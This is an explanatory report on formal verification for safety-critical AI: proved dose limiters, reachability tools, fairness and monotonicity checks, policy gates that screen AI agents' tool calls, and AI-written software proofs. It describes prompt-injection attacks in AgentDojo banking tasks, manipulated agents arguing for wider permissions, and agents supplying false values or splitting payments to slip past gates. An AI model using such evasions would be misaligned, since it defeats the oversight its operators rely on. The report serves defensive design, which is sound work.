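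The theorem as stated covers only the drug that the network itself has given. A real controller would presumably use a measured level, which includes all the drug in the blood. Extending the theorem to that case looks easy, because the same argument would work if the theorem included the drug already in the blood at the start and its gradual decline.

Rocq also does not check the solver's work. A language called Vehicle translates one specification into queries for Marabou and a statement that Rocq accepts as an axiom, without proof. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the solver or the translation could invalidate the result.

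The patient model is a poor match for vancomycin. The gut barely absorbs the drug, so for severe infections doctors usually give it through a vein, where all of it reaches the blood. If the patient with a level of 20 received 646 mg this way over an hour, the same tank model would predict a level of about 30.4, slightly above the limit. A rule for intravenous doses would be simpler, because raising the level by 10 mg per litre in 50 litres takes at least 500 mg. No smaller dose could push this patient over the limit, however fast it entered.

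Sirman and colleagues built the network to demonstrate the method. They trained it on 50 simulated patients whose doses came from a fixed formula and did not evaluate its performance, so nobody knows whether it would treat patients well.

The Rocq proof does not depend on the network's weights. It holds for any function that obeys the rule, including an unverified network behind a guard that caps each dose at the permitted maximum. For this limit, a guard would therefore give the same protection.

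### Following a controller step by step

Closed-loop reachability is a more general way to study a network that acts repeatedly. A tool starts with a set of possible states, calculates every action the network could take, uses the environment model to find every state that could follow, and repeats the process from those states. Sasaki reports on a competition for such tools and describes it as a complement to VNN-COMP, which examines networks without the systems they control.

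The main difficulty is that small errors build up over repeated steps. Suppose a controller corrects a deviation *x* by adding −0.5*x* at every step, so that each deviation is half the last. If *x* starts between −1 and 1, the correction is between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that adds these two ranges as if they were independent gives a bound of 1.5 on the size of the next deviation. After ten steps its bound is almost 58, while the real deviation is less than 0.001. Better tools account for the link between the two ranges, but they still have to approximate somewhere when applied to real networks and environments.

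Sirman and colleagues give this as their reason for using Rocq, since step-by-step tools can cover only a limited period. They describe VerSAILLE as the closest earlier work. Its developers derive a rule for the network from a set of control actions that a proof assistant has already verified as safe. Any network that obeys the rule is safe for unlimited time. They demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance.

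Researchers can also train a second network to represent the safe set, much like the function *h* in a control barrier function, and then verify that network. The proof must show that every state in the set respects the limits and that the controller keeps the system in the set. In the 2026 competition, the best tools proved this for six of 12 such networks and found counterexamples for the other six, so a learned safe set needs checking before a guard relies on it.

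### Monotonicity and fairness in lending

A bank can require a credit model to have reasonable properties, such as monotonicity, even though it cannot prove that the model's predictions are right. Monotonicity means that the output moves in only one direction as an input rises. For example, if two applicants differ only in income, the one who earns more should never receive the higher estimate of default risk.

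To check this, a tool compares two copies of the model and searches for two applicants who differ only in income, where the higher earner gets the worse score. The standard language for VNN-COMP specifications could not directly relate two copies of a network until a new version came out in 2026. One benchmark that uses the new version contains 50 monotonicity queries about the ACAS Xu networks. Four tools found a counterexample to every one, which shows that a network can fail to be monotonic even when the data suggests it should be.

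Many lenders use tree ensembles instead of neural networks. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends in a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all the trees. Suppose a risk score comes from two very small trees:

| Income | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30,000 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 30,000 to 50,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Above 50,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An applicant whose income rises from 49,000 to 51,000 goes from a score of 2 to a score of 3, so the model is not monotonic. Checking three cases is enough to find this, because the score is constant between the thresholds. With 20 inputs and ten thresholds for each, there would be 11²⁰ cases, or almost 700 billion billion. A solver rules out large groups of cases at once instead of listing them all, as it does for networks.

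It is often easier to build the property in during training. Popular programs for training tree ensembles let the developer require every tree to be monotonic in a chosen input. If no tree's score rises with income, their sum cannot rise with income either. This one-line proof still holds after retraining with the same setting, but it covers only applicants who differ in income alone. Someone whose income and debts both rise may still get a worse score, and quite possibly should. Monotonicity also does not show that a model predicts well, since a model that gives everyone the same score is monotonic.

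Some definitions of fairness have the same form as monotonicity. A bank could require that two applicants who differ only in sex receive the same decision, and a tool can search for a pair that breaks the rule. NNV, which came fifth in the 2026 competition, includes methods for fairness proofs. If the model never receives the applicant's sex, the proof is trivial and reveals little, because a job title or shopping history may carry much the same information. A stronger rule would also let those related inputs vary, but someone would have to decide how much they may vary before the applicants are no longer comparable.

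Equal approval rates for two groups are harder to prove, since they depend on who applies. If a model approves everyone who earns more than 40,000, its approval rates depend entirely on the applicants' incomes. The proof therefore needs an assumed population as its environment model. A recession or a new advertising campaign can change the population and invalidate the result, even if the trained model stays the same.

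### How far this reaches language models

Among the VNN-COMP benchmarks, the sentence classifier is the closest to a chatbot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units assigns the sentence to one of two classes. One version detects people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical questions. The benchmark's designers generated variants of each sentence by changing letters, words or the whole phrasing. They then found the smallest 30-dimensional box containing the numbers for all the variants.

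The tools try to prove that the small network assigns every point in a box to the right class. They succeeded for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the rest. Nobody verified the language model that produced the numbers. A new phrasing may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

Language models are transformers, networks that also multiply together values calculated from the input, which makes good bounds much harder to find. One benchmark in the competition tests two small transformers that classify images. Although they have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, the winner left 77 of the 200 questions about them undecided. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but a false proof would probably go undetected because the designers had removed most images with a known counterexample.

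Leading language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. In September 2026 the developers of the verifier NeuralSAT proposed a method aimed at GPT-style models, but nobody has proved a useful safety rule for a large language model over the range of text its users might type.

The other obstacle is writing the specification, and larger computers would not remove it. Nobody has a formula in terms of words for "never give harmful medical advice", just as nobody has one in terms of pixels for "shows a tumour". But if a language model acts by requesting payments or prescriptions, ordinary software can compare the amount, recipient or drug name in each request with a written rule.

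## Turning written rules into checks on AI agents

An AI agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, which are ordinary programs that send a prescription, make a payment or open a file. The model can reach a pharmacy or a bank only through these tools, so engineers can put a policy gate in front of them. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends this design in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* and advises developers to treat the model as untrusted.

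The gate does the same job as a run-time guard, but its rules usually start as text written for people, such as a prescribing protocol, a payment mandate or an operating procedure. Someone has to translate the text into logic. A solver can then search for gaps in the rules, and the gate tests each request against them.

### A prescribing rule with a hole in it

Suppose a clinic lets an agent renew prescriptions under two rules. Rule 1 permits a renewal if the drug is on the clinic's list and a doctor has seen the patient within a year. Rule 2 permits any renewal that a pharmacist has approved. In logic:

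allowed = (listed **and** days since visit ≤ 365) **or** approved

The clinic wants to know whether a controlled drug, such as an opioid, can ever pass. The solver looks for a request that is both allowed and for a controlled drug. If the engineers have told it that no listed drug is controlled, it returns a case like this one:

controlled = yes, listed = no, days since visit = 900, approved = yes

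The request passes through rule 2. Whoever wrote that rule was probably thinking of patients who were late for their annual visit. The clinic closes the hole with a ban that overrides both rules:

allowed = ((listed **and** days since visit ≤ 365) **or** approved) **and not** controlled

A counterexample would now need a drug that is both controlled and not controlled, so none exists. The proof no longer needs the assumption about the list, but it does assume that the drug database marks every controlled drug correctly. The United States made the painkiller tramadol a controlled substance in August 2014, and a gate still using July's database would have kept treating it as an ordinary drug.

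This hole is easy to spot in two rules but hard to spot in 200. Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, makes automated searches for such holes practical by leaving out loops and memory, which are hard for solvers to handle. Cedar refuses requests by default. According to AWS, it allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does.

AWS gives examples of the mistakes its analysis finds. In one, the writer typed "and" instead of "or", so the rule permits refunds for customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum", which is impossible. Another rule permits a bulk discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, so it permits the discount at any quantity. The analysis also catches a rule that has no effect because another rule forbids everything it permits.

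Cedar skips any rule that refers to data missing from the request, which is a risk for anyone who relies on bans. Skipping a permit does no harm, but if the "controlled" field is missing and Cedar skips the ban, it could allow a request for an opioid. Checking the rules beforehand against a description of the data catches most such cases, and AWS does this check before running the solver.

### Does the new policy allow more than the old one?

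Rules change, and a reviewer mainly wants to know whether a change has opened anything up. Engineers call this a containment question. The solver searches for a request that satisfies:

allowed by the new policy **and not** allowed by the old policy

The solver searches for a request that the new policy allows but the old one refused. If it finds one, it returns it as an example. If none exists, the new policy is no more permissive than the old one. In an example from AWS, a shop gives a discount on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception to "limited-edition products and more than 200 items". This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks stricter.

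A containment check does not show that the old policy was correct. If the clinic's old rules had the pharmacist loophole, a new version with the same loophole would pass. The check also doesn't detect new refusals. To find those, the reviewer has to swap the two policies and run the check again.

The question comes up constantly with agents, because an agent on a long task keeps needing access that nobody foresaw. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, NVIDIA's account from September, Watson (2026) argues that human review of permissions doesn't work at this scale. Watson starts with a single containment query, then encodes a whole policy for OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a closed environment.

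When OpenShell blocks a request, the agent can propose a new rule. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, a developer approves or rejects it from outside the closed environment. The developer approves the rule itself, for example that one program may write to one folder on one website, and treats the agent's reasons only as background. This is sensible because a manipulated agent can give convincing reasons. To help the developer, the solver either proves that the permissions stay within a set boundary or finds, in the words of NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, "a concrete action that exceeds it".

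In a June draft of this check, *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover*, the developer zredlined (2026) represents each action by the program that makes the request, the address and port it contacts, the type of connection, the method and the path. The solver compares a proposed policy with a maximum that the security team has approved. It also compares the proposal with the current policy, so that a small, exact addition could pass automatically while a broad one goes to a person.

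The June draft could not yet model rules that forbid something, so it could not have analysed the clinic's ban on controlled drugs. It correctly reported such policies as unsupported instead of approving them. In November, Raman (2026) announced in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that NVIDIA was adopting Cedar, partly because comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always produce an answer.

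OpenShell's permissions mostly concern network access. A rule that lets an agent contact a pharmacy's server does not limit which drug it orders, so a clinic would still need a gate that checks the order.

### When a language model translates the rules

Many organisations have hundreds of pages of policy and nobody who writes logic, so vendors offer to have a language model translate the policy into formal rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) advertises automatic conversion from plain English to rules in Cedar. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which uses a different rule language, warns that such a translation carries no formal guarantee. The model may leave out a clause, invent a rule or misstate a condition. The paper recommends checking that every requirement in the document has a rule and that every rule has a basis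 in the document.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often a translation goes wrong. A model with 26 billion parameters extracted rules from the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop, both from τ²-bench, a standard test for customer-service agents. A simple program then compared each rule with the list of tools, and repaired or rejected 37% of the airline's rules and 13% of the shop's because they could not work as written.

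One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools used for authentication, so no conversation could get started. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status. A larger, leading model made some of the same kinds of mistakes. Six of its 91 candidate rules relied on information that the relevant tool does not receive.

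Finding these defects did not require a solver or a proof. A rule can also run correctly and still misstate the policy, so Yu and colleagues tested their rules on recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. In a trial domain, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to in conversations where the agent had done its job correctly.

A solver can check whether two logical translations of the same sentence are equivalent. If one translates "within a year" as "days ≤ 365" and the other as "days < 365", the solver returns the case where they differ, a patient whose last visit was exactly 365 days ago. The test can't detect a misreading that both translations share. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) uses this kind of test in training models to write logic.

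Eventually a person has to judge whether the rules are right, and people are bad at reading them. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied rules for access to cloud systems and found that language models explain them fluently but cannot reason about them precisely. Their tool works out mathematically which requests a set of rules allows, has a language model simplify that description, and rejects any version that strays too far from the original. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task.

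### How well the gates work in tests

On the airline test, an agent without a gate broke the policy in 234 (66.3%) of its 353 calls that changed something, such as a booking. With Yu and colleagues' gate, it broke the policy in 3 of 116 such calls (2.6%). The number of calls that followed the policy barely changed, from 119 to 113. On the shop test, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9% with the gate.

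The airline figure depends heavily on one clause, which requires the customer to confirm changes. If one confirmation can cover several changes, the rate without a gate is only 36.8%. Somebody has to settle such questions before measuring whether an agent obeys a policy.

The gate checks each change in microseconds. When Yu and colleagues instead had a second language model read the conversation and do this check, the average simulation took 74% longer.

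The tests also covered payments, using the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in data that the agent reads. Progent, the rival system in the table, has a language model write new rules for each task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
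| NOMOS gate | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

The test had only 16 user tasks, so the difference between the two defences on ordinary work could be chance. The result against attacks is clearer, and comes mostly from one rule, which lets the agent pay only recipients the user has named or the account has paid before. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill itself, which is where an attacker would put one.

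Users could still lose money despite the zero in the table. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent made the payment that the attacker had asked for but sent it to someone the account had paid before, so the user would have lost the money. The benchmark doesn't count these runs as successful attacks because the attacker got nothing, and the gate correctly followed its rules in letting the payments through.

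Evidence from health care is much thinner. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an Amazon article, uses Cedar rules to limit what an agent that schedules medical appointments can do. The article is a vendor's demonstration with sample code, not a trial in a clinic.

### Checking what an AI writes

A chatbot can do harm without calling any tool, for instance by wrongly telling a patient that an insurer covers a treatment. AWS sells a separate product for this problem, called Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Prove it part 2* describes using these checks for the AI's statements and Cedar rules for its actions.

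The customer uploads a policy document. The system picks out its concepts, splits it into small units, translates those units into logic and combines them into one model. AWS lets the customer review and edit this model. According to *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on AI agents for finance, the underlying method gives each rule a formal version and a plain-language version that a compliance officer can read.

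In AWS's example, an airline accepts corrections to the name on a ticket only by email and within 24 hours of purchase. If a chatbot tells a customer to phone next week, the solver finds that the answer contradicts the rules. But a language model must first translate each answer into logic, and nobody reviews those translations as people can review the one-time translation of the policy.

AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). This is the vendor's own best-case figure. If a chatbot gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, recognising 99% of the correct ones means approving 891 of them. An insurer would care more about how many of the 100 wrong answers are also approved, which this figure doesn't measure. AWS also says, in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails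 add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

### "Medically necessary" and "best execution"

Some rules can't be translated exactly into a formal check. Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, pays for care that is "reasonable and necessary". An insurer's agent could use a measurable substitute, such as requiring six weeks of physiotherapy before a scan for knee pain. But a patient whose knee has locked after an injury may need the scan at once. The check would reject the request, even with a sound proof that it applies the six-week rule correctly.

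Brokers owe their clients "best execution". In the European Union, they must take all sufficient steps to get the best possible result, considering price, cost, speed, the likelihood of execution and anything else that matters to the order. A simpler rule that sends every order to the venue with the lowest displayed price can give clients a worse result. Suppose a client wants 10,000 shares. Venue A offers 100 shares at $50.00 and the rest at $50.05, while venue B offers all 10,000 at $50.01. Under the simpler rule, the order goes to A and costs $500,495, compared with $500,100 at B. A better formula could handle this case, but the law does not specify how to weigh a cent of price against a second of delay.

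*interwhen* (2026), which turns policies into checking programs, notes that even exact rules are hard to check while an agent is halfway through a task, and that instructions such as "prioritize customer satisfaction" are harder still. In an article that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted as *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), Amazon acknowledges that automated reasoning is unsuitable for subjective decisions that need human judgment. A check can still require that a named doctor has recorded a treatment as necessary, which enforces a procedure but leaves the judgment to the doctor.

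People also leave exceptions out of written rules because human readers supply them. Under the clinic's first rule, a patient whose last visit was 366 days ago can't get insulin unless a pharmacist is there to approve it. A human clerk would see that a diabetic without insulin is in danger and would find a way to get them some. If the agent works at night, when no pharmacist is available, someone has to write the emergency exception into the rule.

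The gate also needs facts, and some of them may come from the agent it is supposed to control. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the quantity and product types come from the model's own request. The gate will reject any value outside the permitted range, as AWS points out, but it will not reject a false value inside the range. Another AWS example bans refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but takes that date from the agent's request. An agent that gives the wrong date, by mistake or because an attacker told it to, can get around the ban unless the refund software looks up the date itself.

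In the clinic's second rule, "approved" must therefore come from the pharmacist's own login, not from a field the agent fills in. Yu and colleagues' gate accepts facts only from tool results and user messages. This keeps out facts the model makes up, but a patient can still lie about a recent visit.

### How lawyers and programmers check a translation in Catala

Tax and benefit offices had to turn written rules into code long before AI agents existed. In 2021, Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced Catala, a programming language for laws that amount to a calculation.

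A Catala program contains the text of the law, with each piece of code directly below the paragraph it translates. A lawyer and a programmer work through the text together. The lawyer explains a paragraph, the programmer writes a few lines of code, and the lawyer reads them and suggests cases the code might handle wrongly. The two also write test cases, such as a family with three children and a given income, for which the lawyer works out the correct benefit by hand. When parliament amends a paragraph, they know which lines to revisit.

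Laws usually state a general rule in one place and its exceptions somewhere else, and the programming language Catala keeps that structure. Under section 121 of the US tax code, people who sell their main home can exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from their taxable income. The limit is $500,000 for many married couples who file together. In Catala, the first figure is a default and the second an exception to it. If two exceptions apply and the law gives neither priority, the program reports a conflict instead of picking one, and a lawyer has to work out which one should apply under the law.

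Merigoux and colleagues wrote the rules for French family benefits in Catala and found a bug in the official implementation. They also used a proof assistant to prove that the core steps of Catala's compiler preserve the meaning of a program. They cannot prove that the program matches the law, which still depends on the lawyer's reading of it. Catala also does not define vague terms. For example, a person must decide whether a house was someone's main home, and the program takes that decision as an input.

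A pharmacist and a programmer could translate a prescribing protocol into rules for a gate in the same way. In Cedar, they would have to handle exceptions differently because nothing overrides a ban. To enforce "No controlled drugs, except for patients in palliative care", they would have to write the exception into the ban itself.

### Harm from permitted steps

Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices of up to $10,000 without approval. The agent, or a thief who has manipulated it, makes ten payments of $9,900. The gate approves each one correctly, and $99,000 is gone. The company needs a rule about the total:

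paid in the last 24 hours + this payment ≤ $10,000

The gate now has to account for earlier payments. Cedar keeps no record of them, so other software must keep the total and supply it with each request, and the proof assumes that the total is right. If two requests for $6,000 arrive together and the software updates the total only after a payment goes out, both are checked against a total of zero and both pass. The software therefore has to count a payment as soon as the gate approves it, much as a trading firm has to count open orders in its exposure. The rule would also fail if a second agent had a separate total.

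Different actions can also combine to do harm. A hospital agent may be allowed to open patient records and to send email, but doing one after the other can leak a diagnosis. *Sapien* (2026) presents a language for rules about whole sequences of calls. Its gate adds the requested call to the history and allows it only if the result could be the start of a permitted sequence. The rules can also carry values from one step to the next, so a hospital could require that once the agent has opened a patient's record, it may write only to that patient. *Sapien* also allows conditions in plain language, which a language model judges while the agent runs. These conditions can express more, but no proof covers the model's judgment. *Tether* (2026) addresses the same problem with a verified policy engine that tracks earlier actions.

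A gate that checks one step at a time can leave a task in a bad state. If an agent cancels an old prescription and the gate then refuses the new one, the patient has no medicine. *Soteria* (2026) therefore has the agent write a complete plan and verifies it before any step runs. It proves that each tool call meets the tool's conditions, that the plan can't get stuck halfway, and that every possible path through the plan obeys the policy. The proof relies on a description of what each tool does, so it doesn't hold if the description omits an effect of, for example, cancelling a prescription.

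Rules about history cover only the combinations that someone has anticipated and the steps that are visible to the gate. For example, an agent might renew a patient's lithium and, a week later, a blood-pressure drug that can raise lithium to a toxic level. A rule that compares each request with the patient's other medicines would stop the second renewal, but only if the clinic's record lists the lithium.

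## Proving the ordinary software around the model

A policy gate, a dose limiter and a reactor trip are programs, and a bug in any of them can remove the protection it was meant to give. Bugs in supporting code can matter too, like those in GlucOS's user settings. People write this code line by line and can say what each part is for, which makes it much easier to verify than a trained network.

### What a proof of ordinary code covers

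Equipment in a power station or waterworks receives commands as strings of bytes, and a program called a parser turns them into usable values. Suppose the parser reserves 64 bytes of memory for a message, and the first byte of each message gives its length. If an attacker sends 200 bytes and the parser copies them all without checking the length, the last 136 overwrite whatever the program stores next in memory. If the guard's limit is stored there, the attacker can change it from 5 to 500. To rule out such memory errors, a prover must show that every read and write stays inside the space reserved for it. The proof fails for this parser, with a length of 65 as a counterexample, until a programmer makes the parser reject messages longer than 64 bytes.

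Arithmetic overflow is harder to notice. A pump's firmware, the software stored in the device, might count the delivered volume in microlitres using a 16-bit number, which can't go above 65,535. At 5 ml per hour, the count returns to zero after about 13 hours, so a rule that stops the pump after 100 ml would never take effect.

Other faults involve no technical error. Suppose a payment ledger reads the balances of the payer and the payee, writes the payer's balance minus the payment, then writes the payee's balance plus the payment. If a customer with $100 pays $30 into the same account, the program reads 100 twice, writes 70 and then writes 130, so the customer gains $30. A prover can find this fault only with a functional specification, a rule about what the program should do, such as "a payment never changes the total of all balances".

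category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof of a similar rule for a blockchain. Every transaction that the network accepts must still be able to pay its fee when the network executes it. Accounts keep a reserve for this, but an exception lets some users empty their accounts completely, so the proof had to cover that case too. It concerned a model of the design and took four person-weeks in July 2025.

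### Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines

Proofs about whole programs used to take a huge amount of work. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and keeps other programs apart. A device could use one to run an AI and its guard on the same computer without letting the AI's code overwrite the guard's memory. Researchers proved that the 8,700 lines of C in the 2009 version of seL4 do exactly what the specification requires. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or half a day's work and 23 lines of proof for every line of code.

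CompCert is a compiler that translates C source code into machine code, with a proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. The proof took six person-years, according to the essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, and Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts its length at eight times that of the compiler. In 2011 researchers tested several compilers with randomly generated programs. *Who watches the watchers* reports that they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation steps but some in its unverified front end.

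The cyber resilience essay estimates, from limited data, that the effort needed to verify a program grows with the square of its length. If 10,000 lines take 20 person-years, 100,000 lines would take 2,000. The essay predicted that AI would speed up the work by perhaps three to ten times over the next few years, which would still leave at least 200 person-years for the larger program.

Kleppmann explains that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Even makers of medical devices and aircraft rarely used proofs. Autexier writes that companies have applied formal methods only where they had to, for instance at the higher safety integrity levels, or where a failure would be extremely expensive.

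### What changed in 2026

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because the proof assistant rejects their mistakes, so even thousands of wrong steps don't harm the result. At first they still needed close guidance, and in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert had to act as Claude's "project manager". Later, Paraskevopoulou guided Claude through a proof about one step of another verified compiler without writing any of the proof by hand. Claude produced about 6,000 lines in 94.5 hours, using as a template the proof of a closely related step that human experts had spent several months on.

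Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a much larger result in October 2026. The work was a collaboration with Theorem, a start-up that sells verification. It started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source libraries. A fuzzer runs a small test program on enormous numbers of partly random inputs to try to make it crash. This finds many bugs but covers a tiny share of the possible inputs. At a million tries per second, a fuzzer would need about 38 billion years to try every ten-byte input.

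Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into statements to prove. Each statement is that the test program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition in the code that stops the program if it is false. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved such statements for 239 test programs from 123 libraries, and the work took a few weeks. The proof assistant Rocq checked every proof.

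The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needs about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. These proofs are no more compact than seL4's, but nobody has to read them or write them by hand.

They also concern the compiled code, so a proof of this kind about the infusion pump's program would remove one of claim A's assumptions, that the machine code does what the source code does.

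Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, because attempts to prove the code correct failed where it was wrong. One was a buffer overflow, the kind of fault an overlong message can trigger, in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files. Claude also wrote fixes. Where a library needed one, the proof covers the fixed version, so it doesn't help a hospital or utility that still runs the old one.

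### Between the proof and a real machine

The guarantee applies to a simplified computer. Each program runs as a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions, with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. The proofs do not cover faulty hardware, interference between threads, libraries that a program loads at startup, or functions that the test programs never call.

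*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers, who acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load shared system code. The choice of processor can affect whether a program crashes. For example, dividing a whole number by zero stops a program on x86, while a RISC-V processor returns a number and continues.

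Leip's team published a proof about a complete run of an x86 program eight days after Anthropic's announcement. The proof was difficult partly because the instruction set was harder, and partly because the standard library runs a long start-up routine before an ordinary Linux program reaches its own code. One function in that routine, which compares two pieces of text, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version that Leip's team had to verify, compared with 14 instructions and four jumps for its equivalent in the simpler library that Anthropic used.

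The x86 proof assumes a specific processor model, an operating system that always grants requests for memory, and no interference from other programs. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, as long as it does nothing forbidden before crashing. A run-time guard would need either a stronger guarantee or a pump that stays off until the guard is running.

### Code that runs perfectly and does the wrong thing

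A program can deliver ten times the right dose without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect them because nothing visibly fails. The table adds a switching error to the three invented faults from the start of this section.

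| Fault | Result | Does a no-crash proof rule it out? | A rule that would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser copies an overlong message | Attacker can change the guard's limit | Yes | None needed |
| Volume count returns to zero | Pump runs past its 100 ml stop | No | The count always equals the volume sent |
| Customer pays the same account | Ledger creates $30 | No | A payment never changes the total |
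| Relay looks up the wrong breaker | A healthy line goes dead | No | The relay opens only breakers on the faulty line |

An assertion can turn one kind of proof into the other. A pump maker could write a test that sends any proposed rate *r* through the limiter and asserts that the command is at most 5. Proving that this test never fails would prove claim A. The developer has to come up with the assertion, but the rest of Anthropic's method stays the same.

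For some libraries, a published standard already contains the functional specification. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the public standard for its data format. The cyber resilience essay had listed zlib among the candidates for a "major, sustained" effort. A dosing algorithm or a bank's fee schedule has no such standard, so somebody in the company has to write the specification.

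Some programs have no exact description. Python's manual leaves many odd cases open, so in practice its main interpreter, CPython, defines the language. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents copy CPython's functions into Lean and test each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. By November a second agent had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of the total. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary code can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

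The testing matters because a proof about a copy applies to the original only if the two behave alike. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that an AI-written copy can leave out an error path without affecting the proof. They recommend translating by fixed rules, since correcting a wrong rule corrects every place the translator used it. Anthropic avoids the problem for its no-crash proofs by working on the compiled program itself.

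Buyers should therefore ask what a supplier has proved. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A pump whose software is proved not to crash and a pump whose software is proved to enforce a dose limit could both carry that label.

### Guards get cheaper, old systems stay hard

A guard of a few hundred lines is far smaller than most of the libraries in Anthropic's study. For a new insulin pump or payment gate, the effort of writing the proof is no longer a good reason to leave the guard unproved. Most of the remaining work is deciding what the guard must do and having engineers review the specification and the hardware model.

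Parsers are another good target for verification because they are fairly small and attackers can choose their input. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes an approach to verifying parsers and decoders in the Linux kernel, which also exposed a defect. Programs that read the messages of a substation or a bank's payment network have much the same structure. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that the need for verification is urgent. With the help of AI, Mozilla repaired 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in a single month of 2026, which exceeds its total for the 15 months before that. Attackers can search for bugs in the same way. Galois also reports that attackers used AI models in an attempted intrusion into the water system of Monterrey, Mexico, which serves more than five million people.

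Equipment already in use will need patches for as long as it runs unproved code. Galois, which sells verification, concludes that mathematical proof has to replace endless patching, but that goes too far for this equipment.

Much bank software is written in COBOL, a language from 1959 with many incompatible versions. Before proving anything about a program, researchers need an exact definition of its language, and one attempt in the 1990s covered only "40% of COBOL", according to the cyber resilience essay. AI could rewrite the program in a newer language, but proving that the new version behaves like the old one would require the same definition. Verifying the compiled code instead would avoid the need to define COBOL, but someone would have to build a formal model of the mainframe's processor.

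Replacing the old program and testing the replacement against a new specification is more practical. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* describes a customer with a 1,500-page specification and an old program that crashed and leaked memory. Theorem condensed the document into an executable specification of a few hundred lines, generated 16,000 lines of new code and checked that the two matched. The customer put the code into service without reading it, so a mistake in condensing the 1,500 pages could have reached the product undetected.

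Hospitals and utilities usually can't prove the software in their pumps and relays correct themselves, because they don't have the source code. In principle they could verify the compiled code instead, but many devices prevent owners from copying the firmware, and an outsider may not know what the firmware should do. Large buyers could use their purchase contracts to ask manufacturers for the proofs and specifications.

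Manufacturers also have reasons to hesitate, since many already have a compiler and testing tools that their assessors accept, and a new proof tool means preparing more evidence. The AI should be easy to justify because the proof assistant checks its work. CompCert and seL4 are still limited to a few safety-critical uses, partly because the code CompCert produces can run more slowly than code from ordinary compilers. The slower speed can matter for a trading firm, but it matters little for a guard that checks one dose every five minutes.

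Any change to the code can also break its proof. AI can probably repair most proofs quickly, but a faster proof does not shorten a regulator's review, and Darlington's first licence prohibited any software changes. According to the cyber resilience essay, operators of critical infrastructure can be extremely cautious even about urgent security patches, because they cannot tolerate downtime. So if a proof attempt uncovers a bug in an approved device, the owner may have to wait a long time for the repair.

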